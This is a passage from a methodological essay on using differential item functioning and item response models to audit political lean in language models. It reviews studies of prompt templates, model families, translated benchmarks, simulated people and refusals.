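Many models are also closely related. Twenty fine-tuned versions of the same Llama model share most of their training and will probably agree on most items, so an auditor learns much less from them than from 20 unrelated models. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, had this problem when they looked for DIF between model families on tests of knowledge and reasoning. They had thousands of models, but some owners had released many versions of the same one, so they kept at most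 five versions per owner and family. They also split the data by owner, so that no owner's models were scored on items chosen using data from that owner's models. To compare rankings, they kept one model per owner and family, which left 204 to 673 models on each test. An auditor of political lean could do the same with open models, although most open models are not the ones that people chat with.

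To study a single model, an auditor can treat prompt templates as the respondents. The auditor can easily write 100 templates, such as "Write an op-ed arguing that..." or "Help me prepare a debate speech claiming that...", and insert every topic and side into each one. θ is then how reliably a template gets a full argument from the model. Unlike a person in a DIF study, who usually belongs to one group, each template belongs to both, because the auditor uses it to request both sides. The comparison is therefore well matched as long as the template itself doesn't favor a side.

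The auditor decides which templates count as equivalent. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) requires rewordings to keep the same task, inserted content, answer format and scoring. A request for an essay and a yes-or-no question are therefore different tests, so the auditor should analyze them separately. Templates that are too similar make a result look more robust than it is, because 100 templates that differ only in a comma will agree with each other. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) recommends six to ten wordings that two experts have confirmed to be equivalent.

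Repeated answers from one model to one prompt are the easiest data to collect, but they are the least useful as respondents because even a thousand of them all share that prompt's quirks. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) points out that the variation between such answers reflects randomness within one pairing of model and prompt, whereas variation between people reflects differences within a population.

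Kishore shows the consequences with simulated data, in which language models grade requests written by learners of English. Repeated runs of the same model and prompt agreed closely, with a reliability of 0.91 to 0.94. But one grade generalized less well to other reasonable prompts and models, with a reliability of only 0.74. Running the same prompt five times raised this to 0.78. Four runs spread over two prompts and two models raised it to 0.88.

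Messing found similar problems in real data. In tests on safety and ideology, the usual standard errors, which ignore the choice of prompt and judge, were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones, so the correct margin of error was two to three times as wide. In the safety data, the choice of model judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, while prompt wording accounted for less than 0.5%. Messing suggests running a small pilot to find out which choices matter before doing a full audit.

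### Choosing the groups

The groups can be the two sides of a topic, with the topics as the items and the templates as the respondents. DIF on healthcare then means that the gap between the model's essays for the two sides is different on healthcare than on the other topics.

The groups can also be model families, such as Llama and Qwen, in which case the respondents have to be models.

Auditors compare languages, or the identities that askers claim, mainly to look for prompt artifacts. An auditor might send the same requests in English and Mandarin, or add "I'm a lifelong Republican" to half of them, and look for topics where the change has an unusual effect. If the model's preference on healthcare disappears in Mandarin, it isn't a topic-specific lean, though it could still affect everyone who asks in English.

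Finally, the groups can be one model before and after a change, such as a new round of training or new standing instructions. DIF on a topic then means the change affected that topic more than others. This is probably the most useful comparison for detecting steering on a single topic, because a developer who wanted to push one issue would have little reason to change the rest.

### One equation for the gap

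A single equation can cover most of these designs. For model m, topic t, template k and side s:

logit P = α_m + β_t + κ_k + s(λ_m + π_t + δ_mt + γ_mk + η_mtk)

P is the probability that an answer meets some standard, such as making the requested argument in full without a disclaimer, and logit P is its log odds. The side s is +1/2 if the request is for the left's position and −1/2 if it is for the right's. Subtracting the log odds for the right from those for the left leaves the terms in parentheses, which together are the gap.

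| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| α_m | The model's general readiness | A cautious model adds disclaimers to every essay |
| β_t | Readiness to argue about the topic at all | Models hedge more on abortion than on road tolls |
| κ_k | How well the template works | "Write an op-ed" gets fuller arguments than "Discuss" |
| λ_m | The model's overall lean | A model argues the left's side better on most topics |
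| π_t | Inequality of the two requests | One side of the topic has stronger evidence |
| δ_mt | Topic-specific lean | A model favors the left on healthcare more than its overall lean would predict |
| γ_mk | Template effect | A request for a union newsletter helps the left's side on every topic |
| η_mtk | Accident of one wording | One phrase about healthcare triggers a refusal |

The first three terms cancel out of the gap because they affect both sides equally. A model that refuses to write either essay on abortion may be unhelpful, but it has no stance asymmetry. δ_mt measures only the topic-specific part of the lean, so the total lean a user encounters on a topic is λ_m + δ_mt.

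The gap is measured in log odds. If the model meets the standard about half the time, a gap of 1.2 means it succeeds on 65% of requests for the left's side and 35% of requests for the right's. If it usually succeeds, the same gap might mean 93% and 80%.

The equation resembles the regression that tests for DIF between two groups. Side is the group, and the first three terms do the matching. The equation assumes that readiness has the same slope on every topic, so it describes only uniform DIF. If a model's preference appeared only on requests that it was already reluctant to answer, the equation would need another term.

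An auditor can fit it with a mixed model, which estimates some terms individually (fixed effects) and treats others as draws from a larger population (random effects). Messing treats prompt wordings as random, because auditors want conclusions that apply to wordings they didn't try, and models as fixed, because auditors usually pick them deliberately. The same choices make sense here, though treating models as fixed means that the results apply only to the models in the audit. An auditor who needs a verdict on a specific topic, such as healthcare, should probably treat topics as fixed. One with hundreds of topics and little data on each might treat them as random, which pulls extreme estimates toward the average and reduces false alarms.

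### Telling a lean from an artifact

Suppose an auditor requests both sides of the healthcare debate with three templates and finds gaps of 1.2, 1.1 and 1.3 between the sides. The average gap is 1.2, and it barely changes with the wording. If the auditor estimates uncertainty from the variation between templates, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.95 to 1.45. This suggests that the model leans toward one side, or at least that something shared by all three wordings produces the gap.

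Now suppose the gaps are 1.5, 0.0 and −0.1. The average is 0.47, but nearly all of it comes from one template, so it looks like an artifact of that template. The confidence interval runs from about −1.8 to 2.7, which is too wide to support any conclusion about the topic. But if the auditor had collected 1,000 pairs of answers per template and treated every answer as independent, the interval would be 0.36 to 0.57, and the auditor would report a clear left-wing lean.

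Using more templates can reduce the uncertainty in the average gap far more than collecting more answers per template. Suppose that gaps vary between templates with a standard deviation of 0.8 and that the model meets the standard about half the time. With three templates and 100 pairs of answers for each, the standard error of the average gap is about 0.49. Collecting ten times as many answers from the same templates only reduces it to 0.46, while spreading the original 300 pairs over 30 templates reduces it to 0.22.

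The auditor can find out what kind of artifact the 1.5 gap is by trying the same template on other topics. If the template also produces large gaps on taxes and gun control, it favors the left in general (γ_mk). If it produces a large gap only on healthcare, the gap comes from the combination of that wording and that topic (η_mtk).

Consistent gaps of 1.2, 1.1 and 1.3 show that the sum λ_m + π_t + δ_mt is probably about 1.2, but not how much of it comes from the model's overall lean (λ_m), the inequality of the two requests (π_t) or the model's lean on healthcare (δ_mt). If all three templates use the same answer format or the same model judge, the gap could also come from that. The auditor needs other topics and other models to separate the three terms, and even those comparisons cannot separate them completely.

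### Why uniform and shared leans are invisible

Suppose a model's average gap over many templates is 1.0 on healthcare and 0.2 on each of three other topics. The auditor doesn't know which topics to use as anchors, so they take the median gap, 0.2, as the model's usual level and subtract it from each topic's gap. The DIF is then 0.8 on healthcare and 0 on the other topics, which correctly singles out healthcare.

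Next, suppose the developer retrains the model and every gap grows by 0.6. The gaps are now 1.6, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8, with a median of 0.8. Subtracting the median again gives DIF values of 0.8, 0, 0 and 0. Users would get better left-wing essays than before on every topic, but the test result would be the same.

This is the ambiguity between impact and DIF, which Wallin and Huang's review, *Differential Item Functioning*, derives for item response models in general. It does little harm on an exam, where a uniform gap between groups is impact and the bias test is only meant to find faulty questions, but in a political audit the uniform gap may be the most important finding.

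Subtracting the median gap can flag the wrong topic. If a model has gaps of 0.8 on three topics and 0 on the fourth, the DIF is 0, 0, 0 and −0.8. The only topic that the model handles evenly then appears to have a right-wing bias. Like purification, this method is reliable only if most topics are free of DIF, and *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (2021) gives the exact condition.

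Adding more models creates a similar problem, because π_t absorbs any lean that all the models share. Suppose three models have no overall lean and have healthcare gaps of 1.4, 0.5 and 0.5. The equation attributes the average gap, 0.8, to a difference in difficulty between the two requests, and gives the models topic-specific leans of 0.6, −0.3 and −0.3. But if the requests were equally hard and all three models learned to favor the left on healthcare from the same web pages, the second and third models would look slightly right-wing on healthcare even though both argue the left's side better.

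No statistical adjustment can separate π_t from a lean that all the models share on a topic, because an auditor can add any amount to π_t and subtract it from every model's δ_mt without changing any predicted answer. To get a unique solution, the auditor has to impose a rule, usually that the models' topic-specific leans sum to zero on each topic. Zheng and Yang use a rule of this kind for model families, defining each family's effect on an item as its deviation from the average across families. This suits their question, which is whether some items favor one family over another, but it cannot show that an item favors all of them.

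To measure a uniform or shared lean, an auditor needs a neutral reference point from outside the model's own answers. Auditors can get one in several ways.

### Other models and people as benchmarks

The easiest benchmark to obtain is another model. If one model has a healthcare gap of 1.4 and the reference models have a gap of 0.5, a difference between the two requests can't easily explain the extra 0.9, because every model received the same two. But this only shows that the model leans further left than the others.

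Models can also agree because they have the same flaw. Kishore made all the model graders in the simulated data, but none of the human ones, prefer longer answers. The statistics for reliability and for agreement with human graders looked excellent, and the shared preference increased the apparent signal. Kishore could detect this preference only by checking whether the difference between model and human grades depended on length. Reference models deliberately trained to lean left or right avoid part of this problem, because the auditor knows which way they differ.

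People are a more independent benchmark. An auditor could hire writers from both parties to produce both healthcare essays and use the gap between the essays to estimate π_t. This would be expensive, and tasks that are hard for people may not be hard for models. More commonly, researchers have people and models answer the same questions and place both on one scale. For example, *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) asks models to vote on motions that real parties have voted on. It fits a formula relating the parties' votes to experts' ratings of their ideology, then applies that formula to the models' votes.

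The result depends heavily on which people the auditor compares the models with. Aldahoul and colleagues compared their models with members of the US Congress, Supreme Court justices and voters. Compared with members of Congress, the models looked fairly moderate on the main partisan dimension. Compared with voters, every model was on the Democratic side, and the most liberal were well to the left of the average strong Democrat. The order of the models also changed. GLM 5 Turbo was among the most conservative models on the congressional scale and among the most liberal on the voter scale, while the reverse was true of Phi 3.5 MoE.

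Apart from the comparison group, the results could differ between scales because each scale used different questions and because the prompts told the models to pretend to be a legislator, a judge or a voter. Aldahoul and colleagues therefore describe their results as positions that a model expresses in a given role. Still, it would be hard to defend calling GLM 5 Turbo simply left-wing or right-wing on this evidence.

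A shared scale also assumes that the questions work the same way for models as for people, which is what DIF tests are supposed to check. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), who oppose giving human tests to AI, argue in *Position* that researchers have to establish measurement invariance before they compare scores. They give the example of personality tests in which some items are worded in the opposite direction, so a model that always picks the same option scores near the middle of the scale, close to the human average. On a political questionnaire with balanced wording, that model would look like a centrist.

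### What political scientists found when they tried this

Political scientists faced the same problem when they studied whether legislators represent their voters. They measured legislators' positions from votes on bills and voters' positions from survey answers, so the two groups started out on separate scales. A popular solution is joint scaling, in which researchers ask survey respondents how they would have voted on real bills and assume that these shared items have the same parameters in both groups.

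In a preliminary draft, *Has Joint Scaling Solved the Achen Objection to Miller and Stokes?*, Lewis and Tausanovitch (2013) tested the assumption that shared items work identically for officials and survey respondents. They used data from two influential studies and rejected the assumption in both. In one study, respondents read short descriptions of up to 27 Senate bills. A model that forced the shared items to work identically for both groups correctly predicted 81% of senators' votes on those bills. Letting the items work differently for each group raised this to 88%, while the figure for survey respondents stayed close to 76%. The second study gave similar results, with correct predictions of officials' positions on the shared items rising from 82% to 88%.

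They suggest that the two groups were in effect answering different questions. A survey respondent quickly judges a few bullet points, whereas a senator has staff, lobbyists and a detailed bill that may be partly about something else. The error could also be large enough to change the conclusions. In the first study, shifting all the senators by half a standard deviation relative to the public would have worsened the fit no more than assuming shared items already had.

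Jessee (2016), in *(How) Can We Estimate the Ideology of Citizens and Political Elites*, also warned that joint scaling can go wrong and proposed a check, which Shiraito, Lo and Olivella (2022) describe in *A Non-parametric Bayesian Model for Detecting Differential Item Functioning*. The researcher estimates the item parameters from legislators alone and uses them to place the voters, then does the reverse. If nobody's position changes much, a joint scale is reasonably safe. In a 2008 survey of 32,800 people that included eight real votes, Jessee found that joint scaling worked fairly well.

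Shiraito and colleagues reanalyzed that survey with a method that allows clusters of voters to have their own item parameters. About 73% of voters shared the legislators' parameters, and 27% did not. The evidence for the split was mixed. One standard measure of fit favored separate clusters, but another, which penalizes extra parameters more heavily, favored a single scale. Even so, asking which voters fit a joint scale is better than asking whether the scale is valid for everyone. An auditor could similarly ask which models respond to political questions the way people do, and compare only those with people.

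The same studies suggest other cautions for audits. In Lewis and Tausanovitch's data, the joint scale fitted the survey respondents well and the senators badly, largely because there were far more respondents. When Aldahoul and colleagues place 41 models among 60,000 voters, the voters' answers effectively determine what left and right mean. The Supreme Court scale has 40 models and only 16 justices, so the models' own answers strongly influence the scale used to measure them. Auditors can also easily do only half of Jessee's check, which is to place models using item parameters estimated from people. The other half is to place people using item parameters estimated from models, and a few dozen related models are a poor basis for those estimates.

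### Requests that are equal by design

An auditor can try to make π_t zero instead of estimating it. For example, they could invent a bill on school funding, describe it in one paragraph and ask the model to argue for it. Half the prompts would name a Democratic senator as the sponsor and the other half a Republican. The bill and the evidence are identical, so if the model consistently writes better essays for the Democrat's bill, the difficulty of the task can't be the reason.

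These symmetric requests can detect the uniform lean that median anchoring missed. In the earlier example, every gap grew by 0.6 after retraining. If the gap on the invented bills also grew from 0 to 0.6, the model has developed an overall lean. If that gap stayed at 0, retraining may have improved the model's use of evidence that happens to favor the left, or changed its policy views without making it favor a party.

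That last possibility is the main weakness of the approach. Symmetric requests measure how a model treats parties or politicians, and a model could treat both parties equally while arguing much better for public health insurance than against it. The zero is only useful for the Affordable Care Act pair if the model has the same overall lean on both kinds of request. A developer could also train a model on requests like these, which would remove the lean on the benchmark but leave it on real topics.

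An auditor should therefore use several types of symmetric request. Lewis and Tausanovitch show that with one shared item, a researcher can always shift and stretch one group's scale until the item fits perfectly, so the data can never contradict the assumption that the item works the same way in both groups. With several items, the same shift has to fit all of them. If invented bills, mirrored scandals and requests for jokes about each party all give a gap near 0.6, the estimate of the overall lean is fairly credible. If they give 0.6, 0 and −0.4, there may be no single overall lean to measure.

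### Comparing a model with its earlier version

The earlier version of a model is often the best reference for detecting a change. Both versions receive the same two requests, so π_t cancels when the auditor subtracts the old gap from the new one, provided that the requests are as unequal for the new version as for the old. In the retraining example, the subtraction gives 0.6 on every topic, revealing the uniform shift. It would also reveal a change in healthcare alone. The auditor can't tell from this comparison whether the earlier version was neutral.

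Aldahoul and colleagues gave survey questions to three base models, which developers train only to predict text, and to their chat versions. Each chat version scored further left than its base model, by 1.0 to 3.4 points on a scale where the average strong Democrat scored about −3 and the average strong Republican about +4. This is good evidence that the later training changed the models' answers, since the questions were the same.

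It is weaker evidence that the training replaced neutral views with left-wing ones, because the base models gave a nearly even mix of liberal and conservative answers, as a model that didn't understand the questions would. A fourth base model, Mistral Nemo, chose the first option on every question, so Aldahoul and colleagues excluded it. The other three mostly gave the same answers when the options were reversed, so they weren't simply choosing by position. Still, Mistral Nemo shows how a change in answering habits can look like a change in politics. For a cleaner test, an auditor could compare two chat versions that handle the format equally well. The auditor could also repeat the comparison with several templates, because an update can change a model's reaction to a particular wording as easily as its political lean.

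## Item bias tests already run on language models

Researchers have run these tests on language models mostly with exam questions, where an answer is right or wrong and θ stands for ability. The results give an auditor a baseline for how often items function differently for reasons unrelated to political lean.

### Chatbots and students

Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, compared chatbots with people on two tests. One was a high school chemistry test with 22 multiple-choice questions, which 931 students had taken. The other was the 40-question quantitative section of a university entrance exam, which more than 4,800 people had taken. Six chatbots, an older and a newer one from each of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, took both tests 20 times. On each test, the people were the reference group and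 the 120 chatbot attempts were the focal group.

On the chemistry test, the two groups had similar averages and very different results on single questions:

| Chemistry question | Students correct | Chatbots correct |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 92% | 48% |
| 16 | 43% | 92% |
| 20 | 55% | 100% |
| 22 | 66% | 24% |
| Average of all 22 | 71% | 76% |

The Mantel-Haenszel test flagged 17 of the 22 chemistry questions and 29 of the 40 entrance exam questions for DIF. Logistic regression flagged ten on each test, all of which the Mantel-Haenszel test also flagged. Much of the difference probably comes from the cutoffs, since Zeinfeld and colleagues counted a regression result only if the extra terms raised R² by at least 0.035.

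Neither test flagged question 20, despite the gap of 45 points, probably because no chatbot got it wrong. That makes the common odds ratio zero and its logarithm undefined. An audit of political requests could easily have the same problem. If a model always writes the essay for one side and often refuses the other, the results might omit the most extreme asymmetry in the audit.

If the 17 flagged questions out of 22 do have DIF, the score used for matching is a poor measure of a common ability. The 120 attempts also come from only six models, so the significance tests overstate the evidence for DIF.

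Zeinfeld and colleagues included a check for false alarms that auditors could copy. They made 50 datasets in which a random sample of students replaced the chatbots, and ran both tests again. These students differ from the rest only by chance, so any flag is a mistake. The check is somewhat too easy to pass, though, because the students answer independently of each other, while repeated attempts by one chatbot are not independent. A stricter version would use stand-in groups whose answers are as clustered as the chatbots' answers.

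Two of the same researchers had earlier tested respondents instead of questions. *Applying Item Response Theory to Distinguish Between Human and Generative AI Responses* (Strugatski and Alexandron, 2024) used person-fit statistics, which measure how unusual someone's pattern of answers is given their total score. Suppose a test has five questions, ordered from easiest to hardest for students. A student with three correct answers will usually have solved the three easiest. A chatbot with the same score might have solved the easiest question and the two hardest. One of the statistics counts the pairs of questions in which a respondent missed the easier one and solved the harder one, which gives zero for this student and four for the chatbot.

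Strugatski and Alexandron compared three chatbots with people on two tests, using four such statistics. The chatbots' patterns were significantly more unusual than people's in all 24 comparisons. The chatbots differed from each other on three of the four statistics on each test, so it is doubtful that they form one group with one kind of DIF. As with anchor items, the majority defines what is normal, so the method works less well as chatbots make up more of the data.

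Two respondents can get the same total on a political questionnaire while holding different views. If a model endorses statements that only the far left usually endorses but rejects mild ones that most of the left accepts, it can get a moderate total without holding moderate views.

### Model families

Zheng and Yang tested for DIF between five families of open models (Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi), with no human participants, to see whether it affects which model ranks higher. They used five benchmarks. MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro cover academic subjects, BIG-Bench Hard consists of difficult reasoning tasks, HellaSwag tests whether a model can tell how an everyday description continues, and WinoGrande tests whether it can tell what an ambiguous word such as "it" refers to.

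Their model for item i, model m and family f is:

logit P = η_im + b_i + δ_if

Here b_i is the easiness of the item, so a higher value means an easier question, and δ_if is the family effect, meaning how much better or worse the family does on this item than its abilities predict. The term η_im stands for the model's ability on that item. It replaces the single θ with many abilities, because a model can be good at law and bad at algebra. The procedure has five steps:

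1. Estimate η from the pattern of right and wrong answers, without using the family labels. The number of abilities is the smallest that predicts held-out answers about as well as the best number does. It ranged from 8 on WinoGrande to 128 on MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard.
2. Hold η fixed and estimate the family effects, with a penalty that shrinks poorly supported ones toward zero.
3. Score each item's DIF as the distance between its most favored and least favored family.
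4. Within each subject and band of easiness, keep the half of the items with the least DIF, and weight them so that every subject and band counts as much as before. Repeat the whole analysis three times, as in purification.
5. Use the remaining items to score models from owners whose data played no part in choosing them.

The overall rankings barely changed. Only 2.5% to 4.2% of all pairs from different families switched places. But among pairs that had been within one percentage point of each other, a large share did. Since any shorter test shuffles close pairs to some extent, Zheng and Yang compared the result with 1,000 random selections of the same length and the same mix of subjects and easiness:

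| Benchmark | Near-tied pairs reversed, low-DIF items | Near-tied pairs reversed, random items | Excess, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 47.1% | 18.5% | 28.6 |
| MMLU | 40.7% | 16.3% | 24.4 |
| HellaSwag | 30.9% | 11.4% | 19.5 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 42.1% | 25.2% | 16.9 |
| WinoGrande | 33.8% | 34.7% | −0.9 |

On MMLU-Pro, when two models had close scores, their order on the full benchmark predicted their order on the low-DIF half hardly better than chance.

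No model family scored higher on every benchmark after the high-DIF items were dropped. The average score of a set of Gemma models, for example, rose by 2.0 points on MMLU but fell by 0.5 points on HellaSwag. This is evidence against the idea that the benchmarks as a whole are biased toward one developer.

Family DIF also explains only part of the reversals. On the four affected benchmarks, Zheng and Yang found that near-tied models from the same family switched places about 10 points more often than with random items. For pairs from different families, the increase was another 6.7 to 18.0 points larger. When they estimated η with a different method, the main result shrank to between 7.5 and 23.1 points, and on BIG-Bench Hard it fell by more than half. There is therefore good evidence that the choice of items can decide a close ranking, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

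The same caution seems right for rankings of political even-handedness. If two models are one point apart, an auditor should check whether they rank in the same order on a different selection of topics before reporting that one is more even-handed.

### Do the same items show DIF again?

Differential item functioning that came only from noise would not recur in new data. To check for this, Zheng and Yang estimated the family effects separately in two halves of the models, which they had split by owner. On every benchmark, the effects in the two halves agreed more closely than in any of 500 random reshufflings. The typical correlation between the halves ranged from 0.31 on HellaSwag to 0.59 on BIG-Bench Hard.

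The two halves agreed only weakly on individual items. Of the 20% of items with the most DIF in one half, 32% to 39% were also in the top 20% in the other half, compared with 20% expected by chance. When an item was in the top 20% in both halves, the most favored family was the same in 44% to 73% of cases. DIF between families is real, but a flag on a single item is weak evidence.

WinoGrande's family effects replicated as well as most, but removing its high-DIF items didn't reverse the order of more close pairs than chance. DIF can therefore be stable without changing the conclusion people care about, perhaps because effects on different items cancel out.

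### What do the flagged items have in common?

DIF that replicates should have a cause. To look for one, Zheng and Yang took 50 items from each benchmark that had high DIF in both halves, and paired each with a low-DIF item from the same subject and easiness band. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 labeled all 500 items for ten features, such as whether an item needed arithmetic, factual knowledge, common sense or attention to a negation, without being told which items had high DIF.

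A feature counted as an explanation only if the labels from both models showed a significant difference of at least eight percentage points in the same direction, and if that direction appeared in at least three benchmarks. No feature met these criteria. Reasoning about space and time came closest. It was 9.6 points less common in high-DIF items according to GPT-5.5's labels, but the difference was 0.8 points with GPT-5.4's labels, and neither difference was statistically significant.

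The DIF could still have a cause in the content. The ten features are broad and could miss a narrow cause, such as one model family having trained on a certain textbook. The two labelers agreed fairly well, but nobody checked their labels against human experts, and they may make the same mistakes because they are models from the same company.

The matching matters even more, because each pair came from the same subject, so the audit could not detect DIF caused by the subject. Another part of the analysis suggests that families do have consistent strengths and weaknesses by subject, even though the individual items on which these show up are hard to predict. On the three benchmarks with several subjects or tasks, Zheng and Yang picked out the ones that most favored or disfavored each family in one half of the data. The direction was the same in the other half in 58 of 60 cases.

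School tests show a similar pattern. Maeda and Lu (2025), in *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, analyzed 42,180 school test items and found that the words linked to DIF often reflected sub-domains the tests were meant to cover. For example, "triangle" might be associated with DIF because one group is relatively better at geometry, which belongs on a mathematics test. Removing such items would reduce what the test covers without making it fairer.

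On an exam, this is a reason to keep the item unchanged, but in a political audit the same statistical result could be the main finding. If a model's DIF is concentrated on the healthcare items, and the audit was meant to cover healthcare, the auditor may have found a topic-specific lean.

### One trait or several?

The geometry example illustrates the main rival explanation of DIF, a second trait that the tester didn't match on. In that case, there may be nothing wrong with the items.

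Suppose a questionnaire has 16 statements about the economy and four about abortion. Two companies' models have the same position on the economy. On abortion, one company's models are at +1 and the other's at −1, so with a = 1 and b = 0 they agree with a liberal statement 73% and 27% of the time. An auditor can correctly describe these answers in two ways. Fitting a single left-right trait gives a θ that depends mostly on the economic statements, and DIF on all four abortion statements. Fitting two traits gives no DIF, only impact on the second trait.

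The name an auditor gives the gap does not change the response a user gets when asking about abortion. It is more useful to test whether the gap appears on all four statements and persists when the auditor rewrites them. If it does, the model leans to one side on the topic. If the gap appears on only one statement, that statement's wording is a better explanation than a second trait.

Each trait added to the model can absorb some of the DIF the auditor is looking for. With 128 abilities, some may happen to separate Qwen from Llama, and the difference between the families then counts as ability instead of DIF. An auditor who gave every political topic its own trait could never find DIF between topics.

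Zheng and Yang tried to settle this for their benchmarks by swapping low-DIF items for rejected ones that required nearly the same abilities. If close pairs still reversed more often with the low-DIF items, a different mix of abilities would be an unlikely reason. The attempt mostly failed because too few items matched. Under a strict definition of "nearly the same", they could match only one pair of items on MMLU and 28 on MMLU-Pro, out of many thousands. Even on WinoGrande, substitutes existed for only 31% of the low-DIF half by weight. On most of these benchmarks, the data can't separate DIF from differences in the abilities the items require.

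Two existing exam questions that need the same abilities are hard to find, but an auditor who writes the items can easily write six requests about one healthcare policy.

### Translated questions

Translation is a good test of how much DIF to expect without politics, since arithmetic problems have no political slant. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) gave about 100 open models questions from two translated benchmarks, MGSM (250 arithmetic problems in 11 languages) and Global MMLU (400 multiple-choice questions in seven languages). All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, which made them much smaller than the leading chatbots.

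Matching was still necessary even though the same models answered in every language, because a model can be worse at arithmetic in Swahili than in English, so its θ may differ between the two. Dhar and colleagues therefore used as anchors the quarter of the items whose difficulty rank varied least across languages. They aligned each language with English on those items, then tested how far the difficulty of each remaining item had shifted.

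On average, 48.3% of the tested MGSM items and 31.8% of the tested MMLU items, excluding anchors, showed significant DIF relative to English. If we count the 63 MGSM anchors as free of DIF, the share of all MGSM items with DIF falls to about 36%. Swahili raised the MMLU average considerably, with DIF in 69% of its tested items. For the other five languages, the rate ranged from 21% for Spanish to 27% for Japanese.

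Dhar and colleagues estimate that the chance of a correct answer shifted by about 22 percentage points for an average item and about 38 for a flagged one. Some of the flags could still be false alarms, because the standard errors treat the models as independent even though many open models are closely related.

The order of the questions from easiest to hardest was more similar across languages in science and medicine than in other fields. Yet science, technology, engineering and mathematics had the highest rate of DIF, 45%, and the humanities had the lowest, 24%. Both can be true because questions can keep their order while the gaps in difficulty between them change. An auditor therefore can't certify a translated questionnaire by checking rank correlations alone.

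The slopes changed even more than the difficulties. When Dhar and colleagues split the models into random halves within one language, the slopes from the two halves correlated at about 0.6. Between languages, the correlation was only about 0.1. A question's slope, which measures how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, thus seems fairly stable within one language but is a poor predictor of its translation's slope. This suggests widespread non-uniform DIF, but the researchers couldn't test individual items for it because they had no items with stable slopes to use as anchors.

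### When a language difference isn't DIF

In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave nine chat models seven psychological questionnaires in Chinese and English, five times each. The 157 items included some closer to politics, on moral values such as loyalty and fairness and on support for hierarchy between social groups. In Chinese, the models generally scored higher on loyalty, authority, purity and dominance, and lower on fairness.

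Shao and colleagues also tested each item for a difference between the languages and found that the effects were concentrated in some of the items. They explicitly declined to interpret these effects as DIF in the usual sense because they didn't adjust for a latent trait. That seems right, since if switching to Chinese raised a model's answers equally on every loyalty item, every item would show a language effect even though none had DIF.

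Nine models would be too few to fit an item response model, so simply describing the differences was probably the best available choice. Auditors who compare a model's answers in two languages, topic by topic, are usually in the same position. They can report that the answers differ, but they can identify a topic as unusual only after subtracting the change that affects all topics.

Missing answers complicate the comparison further. After up to five attempts, the models still gave no usable answer to 17% of the items in English and 9% in Chinese. For Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, the figures were 34% and 6%. Shao and colleagues average whatever answers remain, so a model's loyalty scores in the two languages can be based on different items. If those items aren't equally easy to agree with, the scores will differ even if the model has the same attitude in both languages.

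### Simulated people

A stricter test checks whether a whole questionnaire works the same way for models as for people. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) applies such a test to "digital twins", language models told to answer as a particular person. The prompt contains facts about that person, from a few demographic details to their answers to hundreds of other questions. Four models filled in a personality questionnaire that the real people had also completed.

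Zhang and Ma used a network instead of a factor model. Each item is a point in the network, and the links show which answers go together. The equivalent of configural invariance is that the items form the same clusters in both groups, ideally one for each of the Big Five personality traits. An item's loading is the total strength of its links within its cluster, and metric invariance requires each item's loading to be equal in both groups.

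The twins often reproduced the clusters with a 44-item questionnaire. One model, Gemma 4 31B, recovered all five traits regardless of how much information it had about the person. But no comparison with people achieved metric invariance, and more than half of the items had significantly different loadings. The items on neuroticism and openness failed most often. The twins' loadings were frequently higher than people's, which may mean that the simulated people were more consistent than real people.

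A 60-item questionnaire, with another sample of 702 people, gave better results. Fewer than half of the items, mainly three on conscientiousness and one on extraversion, had different loadings, so the twins achieved partial metric invariance. However, the real people's answers did not form five clean clusters, and Zhang and Ma had to remove misplaced items before comparing the rest, which makes the result less impressive.

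More information about each person made the twins better at predicting that person's answers, but it never produced full metric invariance. Accurate prediction is therefore not enough to show that a questionnaire measures the same thing in models and people. Zhang and Ma didn't test scalar invariance, which is required for comparing averages. The twins' answers varied much less than people's, and Zhang and Ma expected this alone to make a scalar invariance test fail.

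Studies in which a model answers as a voter or a senator rely on the same kind of simulation. If simulated Republicans are more consistent than real ones, the results of a political questionnaire could overstate how far apart the parties are, even if each simulated group has the right average.

### How much a flag on a political topic is worth

These studies suggest that an auditor who tests many topics will probably find DIF on some of them, whether or not the model has a lean. Suppose a model has a lean on five of 100 topics, and a quarter of the other topics show DIF for unrelated reasons, which is roughly the rate for translated MMLU questions outside Swahili. A test that detects all five leans would also flag about 24 other topics, so only about one in six flagged topics would reflect a lean. This figure is only illustrative, because the true rate of unrelated DIF for political requests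 could be higher or lower.

Retesting the 29 flagged topics with the same requests would only help rule out topics flagged by chance. The five leans should reappear, and so should most of the topics where one side has better evidence or a phrase in the request affects the model's response. New templates by a different writer would remove many of the flags caused by wording, but topics with unequal evidence would still need an outside benchmark.

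## Item response models of political statements and refusals

Most models attempt exam questions, but a chat model may decline to take a side on a political statement, which usually has no right answer. Anyone who fits an item response model to political answers therefore has to decide how to handle refusals. In *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025) treat refusal and political leaning as separate traits and fit a model to each.

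### A two-stage model

Wachter and colleagues wrote 105 statements about US economic and social policy, such as "Abortion should be illegal" and "Everyone should get access to state-funded healthcare". They tested two off-the-shelf models, ChatGPT 3.5 and the very small Llama 3.2 1B, along with a left-wing and a right-wing fine-tune of each. Every model responded to every statement 105 times in free text.

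Another language model, Mistral Small, then sorted the answers into "strongly agree", "agree", "disagree", "strongly disagree" and "prefer not to answer". Wachter and colleagues left out a neutral option because people choose the middle of a scale for many reasons, including indecision and reluctance to reveal an opinion.

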